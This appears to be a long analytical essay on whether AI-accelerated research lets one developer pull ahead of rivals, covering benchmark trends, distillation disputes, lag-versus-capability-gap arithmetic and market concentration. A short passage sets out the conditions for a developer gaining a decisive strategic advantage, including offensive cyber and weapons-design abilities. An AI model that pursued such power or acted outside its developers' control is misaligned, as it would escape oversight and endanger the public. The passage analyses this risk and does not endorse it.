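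Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration more carefully on four measures. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each record and checked how well they predicted the later part. Three had clearly accelerated: the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. Separate straight lines for ordinary and reasoning models described the trend best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

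The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML tests, showed no acceleration. Those tests give a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions developers have been training for. Epoch AI had only about a year of older WeirdML data, so it could have missed a change. But the contrast with the other three measures suggests that developers made faster progress mainly on the skills they were training.

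### Testing the other explanations

METR's assessment has to rule out a repeat of 2024, when a new training method nearly doubled the pace of progress. The 2024 acceleration cannot explain the recent one at Anthropic, because METR's comparison period starts in March 2024 and almost all of it falls after the change that Epoch AI found. Anthropic's recent pace is therefore faster than one that had already increased.

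A newer change in training methods could still be part of the cause. Developers have been spending heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Popst thinks companies are scaling up expensive methods from a very low starting point, which produces fast gains until the cost becomes too high. METR accepted that causes other than AI were probably important in late 2025 and thought their share had fallen since, but it cannot show the public why it thinks so.

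More computing power is a less likely cause of the faster progress. METR was confident that training compute had not begun to grow faster, and steady growth in compute would have produced steady progress. But METR's conclusion covers only training compute, and a company can also speed up research by giving its staff more chips for experiments.

Tuning to benchmarks is harder to rule out. If Anthropic had recently begun to train its models on tasks more like those in the AECI, scores would have risen faster than ability. Anthropic's models had also improved rather slowly before late 2025, so some of the later speed-up may be catch-up. The 1.4-fold estimate for all developers is a partial check on both problems. It puts progress at 40% faster, compared with 90% in the main estimate. METR also warned that models now score close to the maximum on many of Anthropic's benchmarks, which makes recent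 changes of pace hard to measure.

All these explanations, including the AI one, are limited because the benchmarks mostly consist of tasks with checkable answers. The pace of progress on those tasks could double with a much smaller change in judgement or research taste.

### Whether the speed-up will feed on itself

Cotra expects AI to increasingly speed up its own improvement as it gets better, and calculates that simply extending the trend leads to superintelligence within a year. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't examine the reasons.

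A one-time speed-up would fade. In the growth equation with β at 0.5, imagine that software had been becoming 2.5 times as efficient each year, and AI then makes software progress 2.5 times as fast overnight. If labour uplift stays constant after that while staff and chips grow as before, the easier ideas are used up sooner, and progress slows to 1.6 times its old pace after one year and 1.3 times after two. Uplift would have to keep rising to sustain the new pace, and rise faster still for progress to accelerate further.

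Uplift at Anthropic seems to be rising. By Kwa's figures, code output per person was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Output therefore grew by a factor of 2.3 and then by a factor of 1.4. Two increases are far too few to establish a trend, but they don't show the ever-larger gains that compounding would require.

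Further gains may also have to come from work other than programming experiments. So far AI has mostly sped up that programming, and once it takes almost no time, speeding it up further achieves little. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, most of the AI researchers interviewed said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run. One said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for chips. Choosing experiments better would help, but METR reported that AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. Staff described "signs of life" that this might change soon.

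The benchmark scores can't yet distinguish a faster but constant pace of progress from a compounding one. A faster constant pace would appear as a steeper straight line after October 2025, while compounding would bend the line upwards. Epoch AI had the same difficulty with the acceleration of 2024, when several accelerating curves fitted almost as well as the two straight lines. Anthropic's record since October 2025 is only a year long, and METR could not determine whether the pace had risen by 10% or nearly tripled. A bend in the line would be even harder to detect than a change in pace.

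## What lets one developer pull ahead, and what lets rivals catch up?

If AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, rival developers could fall steadily behind, or they could soon get the same benefit from their own models. The outcome depends on how long a developer can keep an advance to itself, and on how much each advance helps with the next.

### Using the best model first

A developer can use a new model for its own research before anyone else has access to it. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent Codex, wrote in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage" until its general release. Astra had made staff so productive that OpenAI brought some plans forward by six months. Liberty (2026), in *Living One Model Ahead*, quotes the post and asks whether a private lead like this grows faster than it erodes. Days later, OpenAI announced a mathematical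 proof by a model significantly more capable than Astra, which customers had only just received. Meta reportedly pays billions of dollars a year for Claude but can buy only the models Anthropic has released.

In *Concentrating Intelligence*, the economists Korinek and Vipra (2024) describe an "intelligence feedback loop" in which a company with a better internal model builds its next model faster, and could end up so far ahead that it dominates the market. They add that this depends on progress not getting harder too quickly. Otherwise, the leader reaches the difficult ideas first and slows down while its rivals are still finding the easier ones.

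Sottiaux's post is only one manager's account of one company's plans. Other developers have unreleased models too, and outsiders can't compare them. Liberty also thinks a slightly weaker model could help a company more than a stronger one if the company's staff make better use of it.

### Chips, fixed costs and revenue

A developer with more chips can train larger models and run more experiments. It can also hire more easily, because researchers want to work where they can train the best models. Korinek and Vipra report that the computing power used for leading models grew about fourfold a year over 15 years, and spending on it grew about threefold a year.

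Most of this spending is a fixed cost. The computing to train Google's Gemini Ultra cost an estimated $130 million in 2023, regardless of how many people later used the model, and each extra customer costs relatively little to serve. A company with ten times the customers can spread the cost of training over ten times the revenue. As training gets more expensive, a market of a given size can support fewer developers, and it moves towards a natural monopoly, in which one firm can supply everyone more cheaply than several could. But the market is growing too, and in 2024 Korinek and Vipra could not tell whether it would grow faster than training costs.

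In spring 2026, Benjamin Todd estimated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading developers other than Google had grown 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. If training costs kept roughly tripling each year and profit margins stayed the same, the market could support about 1.5 times as many developers at the end of 2025 as at the start. But margins may well have changed, and training costs may have grown faster than that.

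Revenue also pays for more chips, which should lead to better models and then to more revenue. Anthropic caught up with OpenAI despite the advantage this should give the leader, because it was growing about tenfold a year while OpenAI was growing three- to fourfold, by Todd's figures. Money can't always buy more chips quickly. The price of renting them usually falls by about 30% a year, but it had just risen by 30% in four months, and Todd doubted that there was enough computing power for Anthropic to keep growing at its latest pace.

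Investors can also pay for a newcomer's chips before the company has any revenue. Elon Musk's xAI had a model in the top three of a popular leaderboard within 17 months of its founding. Korinek and Vipra take this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could still enter the market.

### The dispute over distillation

Rivals can catch up more cheaply by training on answers from the leader's model. In one case from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Most people also call this distillation, but according to *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, it isn't distillation in the strict technical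 sense, because companies that sell access to a model hide some of the information the original technique requires.

The first large accusation came in February 2026, when Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September, a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the accused. The agencies wrote that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, partly through resellers that hid where the requests came from. They called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development and believed that the Chinese government probably knew about it.

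China's Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless. A spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run *Global Times*).

The agencies claimed that Chinese companies collected American models' answers on a huge scale and that the companies' progress depends on doing so. They supported the first claim with lists of companies, models and methods. They inferred the second mainly from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. This evidence shows that the companies valued the data, but not how well they would have done without it. Some details are also hard to reconcile. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out seven months after R1, so it could only have contributed to later versions.

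Critics of the second claim point to how developers now train models. After a model has learned from a vast amount of text, the developer trains it on worked examples (supervised fine-tuning) and then on its own attempts (reinforcement learning). Lambert (2026), in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, argues that distillation mainly helps with the worked examples. A set of these contains around a million prompts, so 16 million exchanges would be plenty to build several. But the developer still has a great deal of work to do after that stage, and Lambert thinks distillation has mattered less as reinforcement learning has grown. The strongest model is also often not the best teacher. Lambert expects distillation to help most when a developer moves into a subject where American models are far ahead, such as advanced physics.

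*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, makes a similar case. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 with reinforcement learning alone, without worked examples of reasoning. This was less efficient and left the model with some quirks, but it worked. Chinese companies could also pay human experts to write examples, as American companies do. The developer concludes that losing access to American models would not be a massive setback for them.

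Lambert and the agencies disagree about Moonshot's Kimi K3. The agencies say Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data taken from Claude Fable 5, while Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had much effect. The agencies may have evidence they can't publish, and Lambert is reasoning from dates and from how training usually works. Reuters's anonymous sources also disagreed. A US official called distillation the main reason for the narrower gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one of several factors, including better engineering and algorithms.

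Many of the people making these arguments have a stake in the answer. Anthropic sells the models that others are copying, and Zyphra itself trains on other models' answers. The evidence indicates that distillation makes catching up cheaper and probably faster, but nobody has shown that Chinese developers would fall far behind without it.

Anthropic's new defences may provide a better test. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic estimated in October that they had cut the data taken from Claude by around 90 to 99 per cent. If distillation is the core of Chinese development, Chinese models trained since then should improve more slowly. The result will be hard to interpret, because developers can turn to other companies' models and because the tighter US limits on chip sales to China announced in November could also slow progress.

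Distillation also works only on models that a rival can query, so it can't copy a system that the leader keeps for its own research. Even when a rival can query a model, distillation reveals little about how the leader built the model. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too heavily on distillation would leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

### People, papers and weights

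Staff who change jobs can pass on what rivals can't learn from a model's answers, such as which experiments failed. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Korinek and Vipra note that newcomers often have to pay extra to hire from the market leaders. But people also move to the companies with the most money and chips. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI and paid the company $650 million in a licensing deal, which left fewer independent competitors.

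Published methods once spread even faster. Google's researchers developed the Transformer, the design behind today's large language models, but OpenAI was the first company to invest heavily in them. Most developers shared their findings quite freely until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Fierce competition has since made them more secretive, though DeepSeek still published an account of how it trained R1.

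A rival that stole a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves, would have the leader's current model almost at once. It would still need chips to run the model, and the training recipe to build a successor efficiently. A stolen recipe would help for longer than stolen weights if the thief had enough chips to use it. The US accusations of September concern models' answers, so they are not evidence that anyone stole weights or a recipe.

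Some developers release their models' weights for free, which lets a small company start from a good model instead of paying to train one. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 150,000 published models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. But developers often choose openness because they are behind. Meta's first Llama model was clearly weaker than the best models when Meta released it in 2023, and Korinek and Vipra think giving it away was Meta's only way to matter in the market. In 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark without releasing the weights. Open releases can therefore help followers keep up with public models, while the leader's best models stay closed.

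### The same lag can mean a wider gap

These forces act partly on the lag and partly on the speed of progress, which together determine the capability gap. If software doubles every T months and a rival is L months behind, then

gap = 2^(L/T)

The gap here is the ratio of the leader's software efficiency to the rival's, so with a gap of 16 the leader can get the same results with a sixteenth of the computing power. If software efficiency doubles every six months, a rival four months behind faces a gap of 2^(4/6), or about 1.6. If it doubles every month, the same lag produces a gap of 2^4, or 16, and the rival would have to cut its lag to 20 days to keep the gap at 1.6.

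Extra chips also make up for less lag when software improves quickly. A rival with twice as many chips as the leader can make up for being one doubling behind in software efficiency. That is a six-month lag if efficiency doubles every six months, but only a one-month lag if it doubles every month.

Whether faster progress changes the lag itself depends on who speeds up and when. Suppose the leader and its rival both double their software every six months, and the rival is four months behind. The leader then starts doubling every month. The table shows where both stand eight months later, with the lag measured as the time the rival still needs to reach the leader's level.

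| Who speeds up to monthly doublings | Lag | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (for comparison) | 4 months | 1.6-fold |
| Both, on the same date | 20 days | 1.6-fold |
| Each on reaching the same level of capability | 4 months | 16-fold |
| Only the leader | 44 months | 161-fold |

Both developers might speed up on the same date if the cause were a published method, or a released model that everyone could use for research. If each had to automate research with its own models, the rival would go through the same acceleration four months later, so the lag would stay constant while the gap grew tenfold. Faster progress lengthens the lag when the leader's advantage stays private, or when the rival has too few chips to repeat what the leader did. The 44-month figure is based on the assumption that the rival never speeds up, so it is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

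A measurement based on past releases would miss most of this. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes how long ago the leader reached the rival's present ability from how long the rival will take to reach the leader's present ability. Both are four months in the comparison case. In the last row, the first is about seven months, which is the lag an analyst would measure from past releases, but the rival needs another 44 months to reach the leader's present level.

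If the rival is permanently slower, a faster take-off can shorten its lag in time while widening the gap in capability. Suppose take-off consists of ten doublings, and a rival with fewer chips starts four months late and takes one and a half times as long for each. If the leader takes ten years, the rival finishes five years and four months later; if the leader takes one year, the rival finishes ten months later. But when the leader finishes, the gap is 47-fold in the fast case and 12-fold in the slow one. Bostrom's comparison between the length of take-off and the leader's head start therefore also needs to include the rival's speed.

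Imitation shortens the lag by letting the rival skip some of the leader's work. The lag is then the time the leader keeps a model private plus the time a rival needs to copy it. If these are one month and three months, halving the copying time cuts the lag from four months to two and a half. With monthly doublings, the gap falls from 16-fold to 5.7-fold.

Some evidence suggests that copying is getting faster. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras and finds that open models caught up with each era's first closed model in half the time it took in the era before. The paper describes a cycle in which one company jumps ahead and others work out what it did. But three eras give only two comparisons, and the choice of models and tests was partly a matter of judgement.

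Rivals would have to copy the leader much faster than they already do to keep the gap small in a fast take-off, since a new training run for a leading model can take three months. The leader might also keep its models private for longer if it gains more from using them to speed up research than from serving customers. Each month of delay puts rivals further behind when progress is fast.

### How developers compete for customers

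Korinek and Vipra compare AI developers with the online platforms of the early 2000s. Many of those companies lost money for years until one or a few survived in each market and began to earn large profits, which economists call market tipping. Platforms tipped partly because of network effects: each new user made the service more valuable to the others. Network effects are weaker in AI, because one person gains little when another joins ChatGPT. Data from users can improve a model, but they aren't the main source of improvement, and a company that is behind may even benefit more from extra data than the leader if the value of additional data falls quickly. High fixed costs and users' habits push towards tipping in both industries, while the intelligence feedback loop exists only in AI.

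In 2024 Korinek and Vipra observed that developers were cutting prices until they barely covered the cost of running their models. Economists expect this when firms sell nearly identical products. Prices that low leave little money for training, so without outside funding some of the firms eventually have to merge or drop out. Price competition like this is therefore weak evidence that a market will stay competitive.

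Some recent evidence suggests that customers switch developers easily. Xiaomi released its first MiMo models in 2025, and within a year they accounted for nearly a fifth of the text processed on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Meituan, a food-delivery company, released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026 and reached the top three by the end of the month (Gul, 2026, *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*). But OpenRouter mainly attracts people who want to choose between models, and a bank that has built its software around one developer would find switching harder.

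Xu and colleagues built a mathematical model of that kind of customer. In the first of two periods, an established developer sets a fee and decides how much to disclose about its AI model. A second company, the deployer, adapts the AI model for its own product and learns how to work with it. In the second period, a new developer offers a rival AI model, and the deployer can switch. Disclosure makes the deployer's work easier from the start, but some of what the deployer learns from it helps in adapting the rival's model later. The established developer's best strategy depends on how much the deployer's experience reduces the cost of staying with the original AI model.

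| Value of experience with the same AI model | Strategy | Fee | Disclosure | Second period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | "Harvest" | High | Full | The deployer switches |
| Medium | "Defend" | High | Restricted | The deployer stays |
| High | "Dominate" | Low | Partial, but more than under "Defend" | The deployer stays |

Under "Dominate", the developer charges a low fee to encourage the deployer to use its AI model heavily, because the experience the deployer gains makes it harder to leave. Xu and colleagues find that a law requiring full disclosure can backfire in this case. If the developer can no longer expect to keep the deployer as a customer, it raises the fee, and the deployer may invest less in the product despite having more information. This "openness trap", as they call it, can disappear if the deployer's experience is also useful with other AI models.

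The calculation shows that a developer can keep its customers even when a rival has a better AI model. But it assumes that the quality of the models doesn't change, which limits what it can show about take-off.

### From a better model to dominance

A capability lead leads to market dominance only if it lasts longer than customers take to switch and matters for the work they do. A company that wants an assistant to summarise emails may not pay extra for one that can prove theorems. The leader must also have enough chips to serve the customers it attracts, and be able to charge more without losing them to a cheaper model that is nearly as good.

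A decisive strategic advantage requires more than this, but it doesn't require customers. A company could keep its best system entirely to itself and have no market share in it. Four conditions would have to hold:

- The lead covers abilities that bring power over others, such as breaking into computer systems or designing weapons, as well as abilities that improve benchmark scores.
- The leader can turn those abilities into real power before rivals copy them or find a defence.
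- The AI does what its developer wants, or the developer doesn't really have the advantage.
- Nobody who controls something the leader needs is able and willing to stop it.

The last condition is hard to meet, because AI developers depend on suppliers with very few competitors. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculates an HHI of about 1,150 for the use of leading models, but 8,100 for advanced chip packaging and 10,000 for the machines that print the most advanced chips, because a single company makes all of those machines. Akimitsu argues that the danger is a complete loss of supply, since higher prices would add little to the final cost of AI. Being the only maker of a product with no substitute comes close to proving that a firm has power over its customers, though a high HHI alone does not prove it.

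This dependence restrains a leading developer more in a slow take-off than in a fast one. In a ten-year take-off, the leader would need several new generations of chips, and a supplier or a foreign government could withhold them. A six-month software intelligence explosion would run on chips the company already had, so cutting off new deliveries would come too late. The leader's own government could still order the company's data centres to shut down, but only if officials learned in time what the unreleased system could do.

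## How far apart are the leading developers now?

In late November 2026, the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI were roughly level, and Google's were slightly behind. The best open-weight models trailed the leaders by about three to seven months, depending on the test and the definition of lag. Customers, revenue and chips are distributed among developers quite differently from capability.

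### Who has held the top score

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The top-ranked model changed 17 times between February 2024 and the summer of 2026, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, and the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks.

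The count appears to be based on models rather than companies, so it includes cases where a developer's new model overtook its own earlier one. The table lists the record-holders over five months, using Epoch AI's scores as of around the end of May 2026.

| Released | New top model | Developer | ECI | Lead over the previous record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.5 | |
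| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 154.2 | 0.7 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 155.9 | 1.7 |
| 19 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 156.6 | 0.7 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 157.7 | 1.1 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 159.4 | 1.6 |

A different company took the lead in three of these five changes, and OpenAI replaced its own model in the other two. The new leader never led by more than 1.7 points, which is less than the uncertainty in the scores. Anthropic is missing from the table only because GPT-5.3 Codex beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.6 points on the day both came out.

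Leads this small can also be reversed when scores are re-estimated. Epoch AI's estimates from data up to December 2025 put Gemini 3 Pro two points ahead of GPT-5.2. By the following spring, re-estimated scores put GPT-5.2 ahead by 0.3 points, so the index's history now includes a change of leader that the earlier estimates did not show.

The lead changed again in the autumn. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and it scored 174, five points above the previous record (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). By 17 November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which roughly tied with it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, ranks these two models at the top of the index. At 14 points a year, a five-point gap equals more than four months of progress. On 10 November that conversion would have suggested OpenAI was four months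 behind, but it caught up about a week later.

Google's position changed just as quickly. In early September its latest model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 157, about nine points below Anthropic's Fable 5.1. By mid-October Google had released Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 166 and tied with Fable 5.1, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The leaders at that point, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, were only three points higher. Flash models are Google's smaller ones, so most of this apparent catch-up probably came from releasing a larger model rather than from six weeks of exceptional research.

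Other tests rank the top two differently. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), ranks Fable 5.2 first on its own index and GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, although Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, found it weak at software engineering. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports a similar pattern for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which scored a record 170 on a mathematics version of the ECI but 164 on the software engineering version, where Fable 5.1 scored 167.

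### How far behind the followers are

Most measurements of lag concern open-weight models or Chinese models. Epoch AI has used the ECI to estimate the lag for both groups. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of the ECI with only cybersecurity tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's time horizons. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which is meant for comparing models over several years.

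| Followers | Scale | Period or date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | ECI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Open-weight models | ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Open-weight models | Time horizon | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Open-weight models | ECI for cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Chinese models | ECI | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, range 4–14 |
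| Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model | Progress Index | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model | Progress Index | 3 December 2026 | 177 days |

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The model got no worse over the next 29 days, but a lag counted back from today grows by one day every day until the follower releases something new. Averaging the lag over all days therefore gives a longer figure than averaging it over release days. Raschka also gives lags at release for other major open-weight models, ranging from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 to 175 days for Amazon Ergo, released on 1 December 2026.

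Chinese models trail by seven months and open-weight models by only three or four, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. The lags differ partly because the best open-weight models used to be American. Chinese developers took 14 months to pass GPT-4, which raises their average lag. Epoch AI also uses different rules for ties. Its Chinese comparison treats two models as equal if their scores are within one point of each other, while its 2026 open-weight comparison is more lenient toward the trailing model.

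The seven-month average is also out of date. When the data ended in December 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 passed it by about one point in January 2026, according to Epoch AI's later scores. Chinese developers now lead among open-weight models. Amazon's best open-weight model is about three months behind Moonshot's by Raschka's measure.

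The open-weight lag looks longest in cybersecurity. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on that version of the index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The leaders had reached 171 by October. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests. A six-month lag still does not guarantee safety. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

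### Why eight points can mean four months or seven

Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight model scored an average of eight points below the best closed one, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. If scores rise 14 points a year, that gap should equal a lag of almost seven months, but Epoch AI measured a lag of four months. It also compares the gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart.

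Much of the discrepancy comes from the definition of catching up. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model and looks back for the last date when the leading model was not significantly better. To judge significance, it draws many random samples from the benchmark results and recalculates all the scores from each one. The open-weight model counts as having caught up if it beats the older leader in at least 5% of these recalculations, even if the older leader is probably better. If Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher central score, the average lag would be six months.

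The rest comes mainly from releases arriving in steps. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6, on 20 April 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro three days later. The table shows how far behind Kimi K2.6 was on those two days, calculated in several ways. The last column uses a three-point margin for ties as a simple stand-in for Epoch AI's test.

| Date | Best closed model | Capability gap | Gap divided by 14 points a year | Lag if Kimi needs an equal or higher score | Lag if scores within 3 points are ties |
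|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April | GPT-5.4 Pro | 6.1 points | 5.3 months | 5.0 months | 2.4 months |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 Pro | 7.8 points | 6.6 months | 5.1 months | 2.5 months |

The five-month lag is measured from 18 November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro became the first model to beat 151.6. If scores within three points count as ties, the starting date moves to 5 February 2026, because Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro were both that close to Kimi K2.6. This halves the lag, though the models are the same. The release of GPT-5.5 Pro then raised the gap by 1.6 points in a day, but the lag grew by only three days.

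A follower's score usually falls between those of two older leaders, so the estimated gap also depends on which of them the analyst counts from. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* calculates both gaps for Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026. On the ECI, Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind the leader just above it and 5.3 months behind the one just below. Fitting a smooth trend line to each country's models instead gave a gap of 6.1 months. The same trend lines implied that Chinese models would not match Claude Mythos Preview until March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it.

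### Why tests disagree about the lag

The choice of index can matter even more than the definition. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it was about five weeks behind OpenAI on the ECI. Raschka puts it 130 days behind on the Progress Index, counting from OpenAI's release of o1-preview, the first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. On that index, R1 had matched o1-preview but not o1. Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI.

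In June 2026 Jamie Dborin, the founder of the AI company Doubleword, extrapolated the trend in the open-weight lag on the Intelligence Index and found that it would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin used that date in the title of *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*. Dborin then repeated the analysis for 18 measures that Artificial Analysis publishes, including the Intelligence Index. The average lag across them was almost flat, at just under five months for the whole period.

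The two results differ mostly because of coding. Open-weight models' lag had shrunk from 15 months to one or two on the coding index, but had grown moderately on most of the other measures. Tasks for AI agents and short coding problems make up 58% of the Intelligence Index, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, so progress in coding strongly affects the headline score. Developers may have concentrated on those skills because customers pay for them, or because they raise the index score.

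On 3 December, Fable 5.2 scored 368 on the Progress Index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. The gap had not closed on this index, which is different from the one Dborin extended.

An average over 18 tests has its own weakness, because it gives old and new tests equal weight. Suppose closed models reached 98% on an old mathematics test two years ago and the best open-weight model now gets 97%. The measured lag would be at least two years, even though hardly anyone would notice the one-point difference. Cloutier and colleagues consider it a mistake to use one fixed set of benchmarks for all models, since each benchmark belongs to a particular era. The ECI partly avoids this problem by estimating each test's difficulty.

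### Scores from different dates do not mix

Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as new results come in, so a model's score can change long after its release. When GPT-6 Astra first appeared on the index, Lee reported scores of 166 for Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1, a lead of two points. By late October the scores were 169 and 166, a lead of three. Comparing Astra's October score with Fable 5.1's earlier one would give a lead of five points. At 14 points a year, that error would make a lag of about two months look like more than four.

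In November Epoch AI also changed its statistical method, which moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average. Many of the leads in the table of record-holders are no larger than that. A trend that combines scores from before and after the change could also show a small jump caused only by the new method.

The new method also gives the probability that one model is better than another. Bogaart and colleagues report a 99% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Fable 5.1, but only a 72% probability that it is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, which shared the top score with Astra in October. A list of such probabilities would be a better record of who was ahead than a count of changes at the top, since it makes little sense to say that either company led when there was a 72% chance that Astra was better.

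### Market shares, revenue and chips

The HHI varies widely depending on what the shares measure. The table also gives the number of equal-sized participants that would produce each value, which is 10,000 divided by the HHI. The first five rows use figures from Akimitsu, and the last uses figures from Bogaart and colleagues. US competition authorities call a market highly concentrated when its HHI is above 1,800.

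| Participants | Shares of | HHI | Equal-sized equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Leading models released in 2025 | About 490 | 20 |
| Developers | Use on OpenRouter, July 2026 | About 1,150 | 9 |
| Cloud companies | Revenue in 2025 | 1,410 | 7 |
| Chip makers | AI chips supplied | At least 7,400 | 1.4 or fewer |
| Countries | Leading models released, January to July 2026 | 5,539 | 1.8 |
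| Countries | AI computing capacity added since 2022 | About 5,300 | 1.9 |

The value of 490 is based on the number of models each developer releases, so a company that releases ten mediocre models has ten times the weight of one that releases a single excellent one. It makes AI development look extremely competitive, but the same count by country is far more concentrated because almost all of the developers are Chinese or American. In 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models in the sample and American ones released 68. The 2026 figure is provisional because it covers only 23 models.

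OpenRouter's customers aren't typical of the whole market. In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models handled about 66% of the activity there. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that closed models had 80% of all usage and 95% of revenue. A plausible explanation for the difference is that people use OpenRouter especially for models they can't easily get elsewhere, which is why Longpre and colleagues decided against using it as a source. Open-weight models may have gained customers between the two dates, but probably not enough to account for the difference.

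A study of downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, covered June 2020 to August 2025. Downloads became much less concentrated after late 2022, when thousands of people published their own versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. Concentration, as measured by the HHI, began to rise again in 2025 across individual models, developers and countries. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen accounted for 14% of recent downloads, and China's share (17.1%) passed the American share (15.8%) for the first time. These figures are for models less than a year old, because automatic systems keep downloading older ones that nobody really uses. Download counts also don't show whether someone used a model once or built a company on it.

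Revenue is much more concentrated in closed models than downloads or OpenRouter traffic are. In August 2026, Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualized revenue at more than $65 billion. If closed models still account for about 95% of revenue, all open-weight developers together earn roughly 5%, which affects how much they can spend on chips even when their models are only three months behind.

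Computing capacity is concentrated by country too. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the United States has received 72% of the world's new AI computing capacity since 2022, and China about 10%. Capacity added per quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so the most recent chips make up a large part of the total. Developers can rent computing power abroad, so a chip in one country may be used by a developer in another. A forecast of concentration among developers would also need figures for how American capacity is divided among Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others, which the national shares don't provide.

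### Models missing from the rankings

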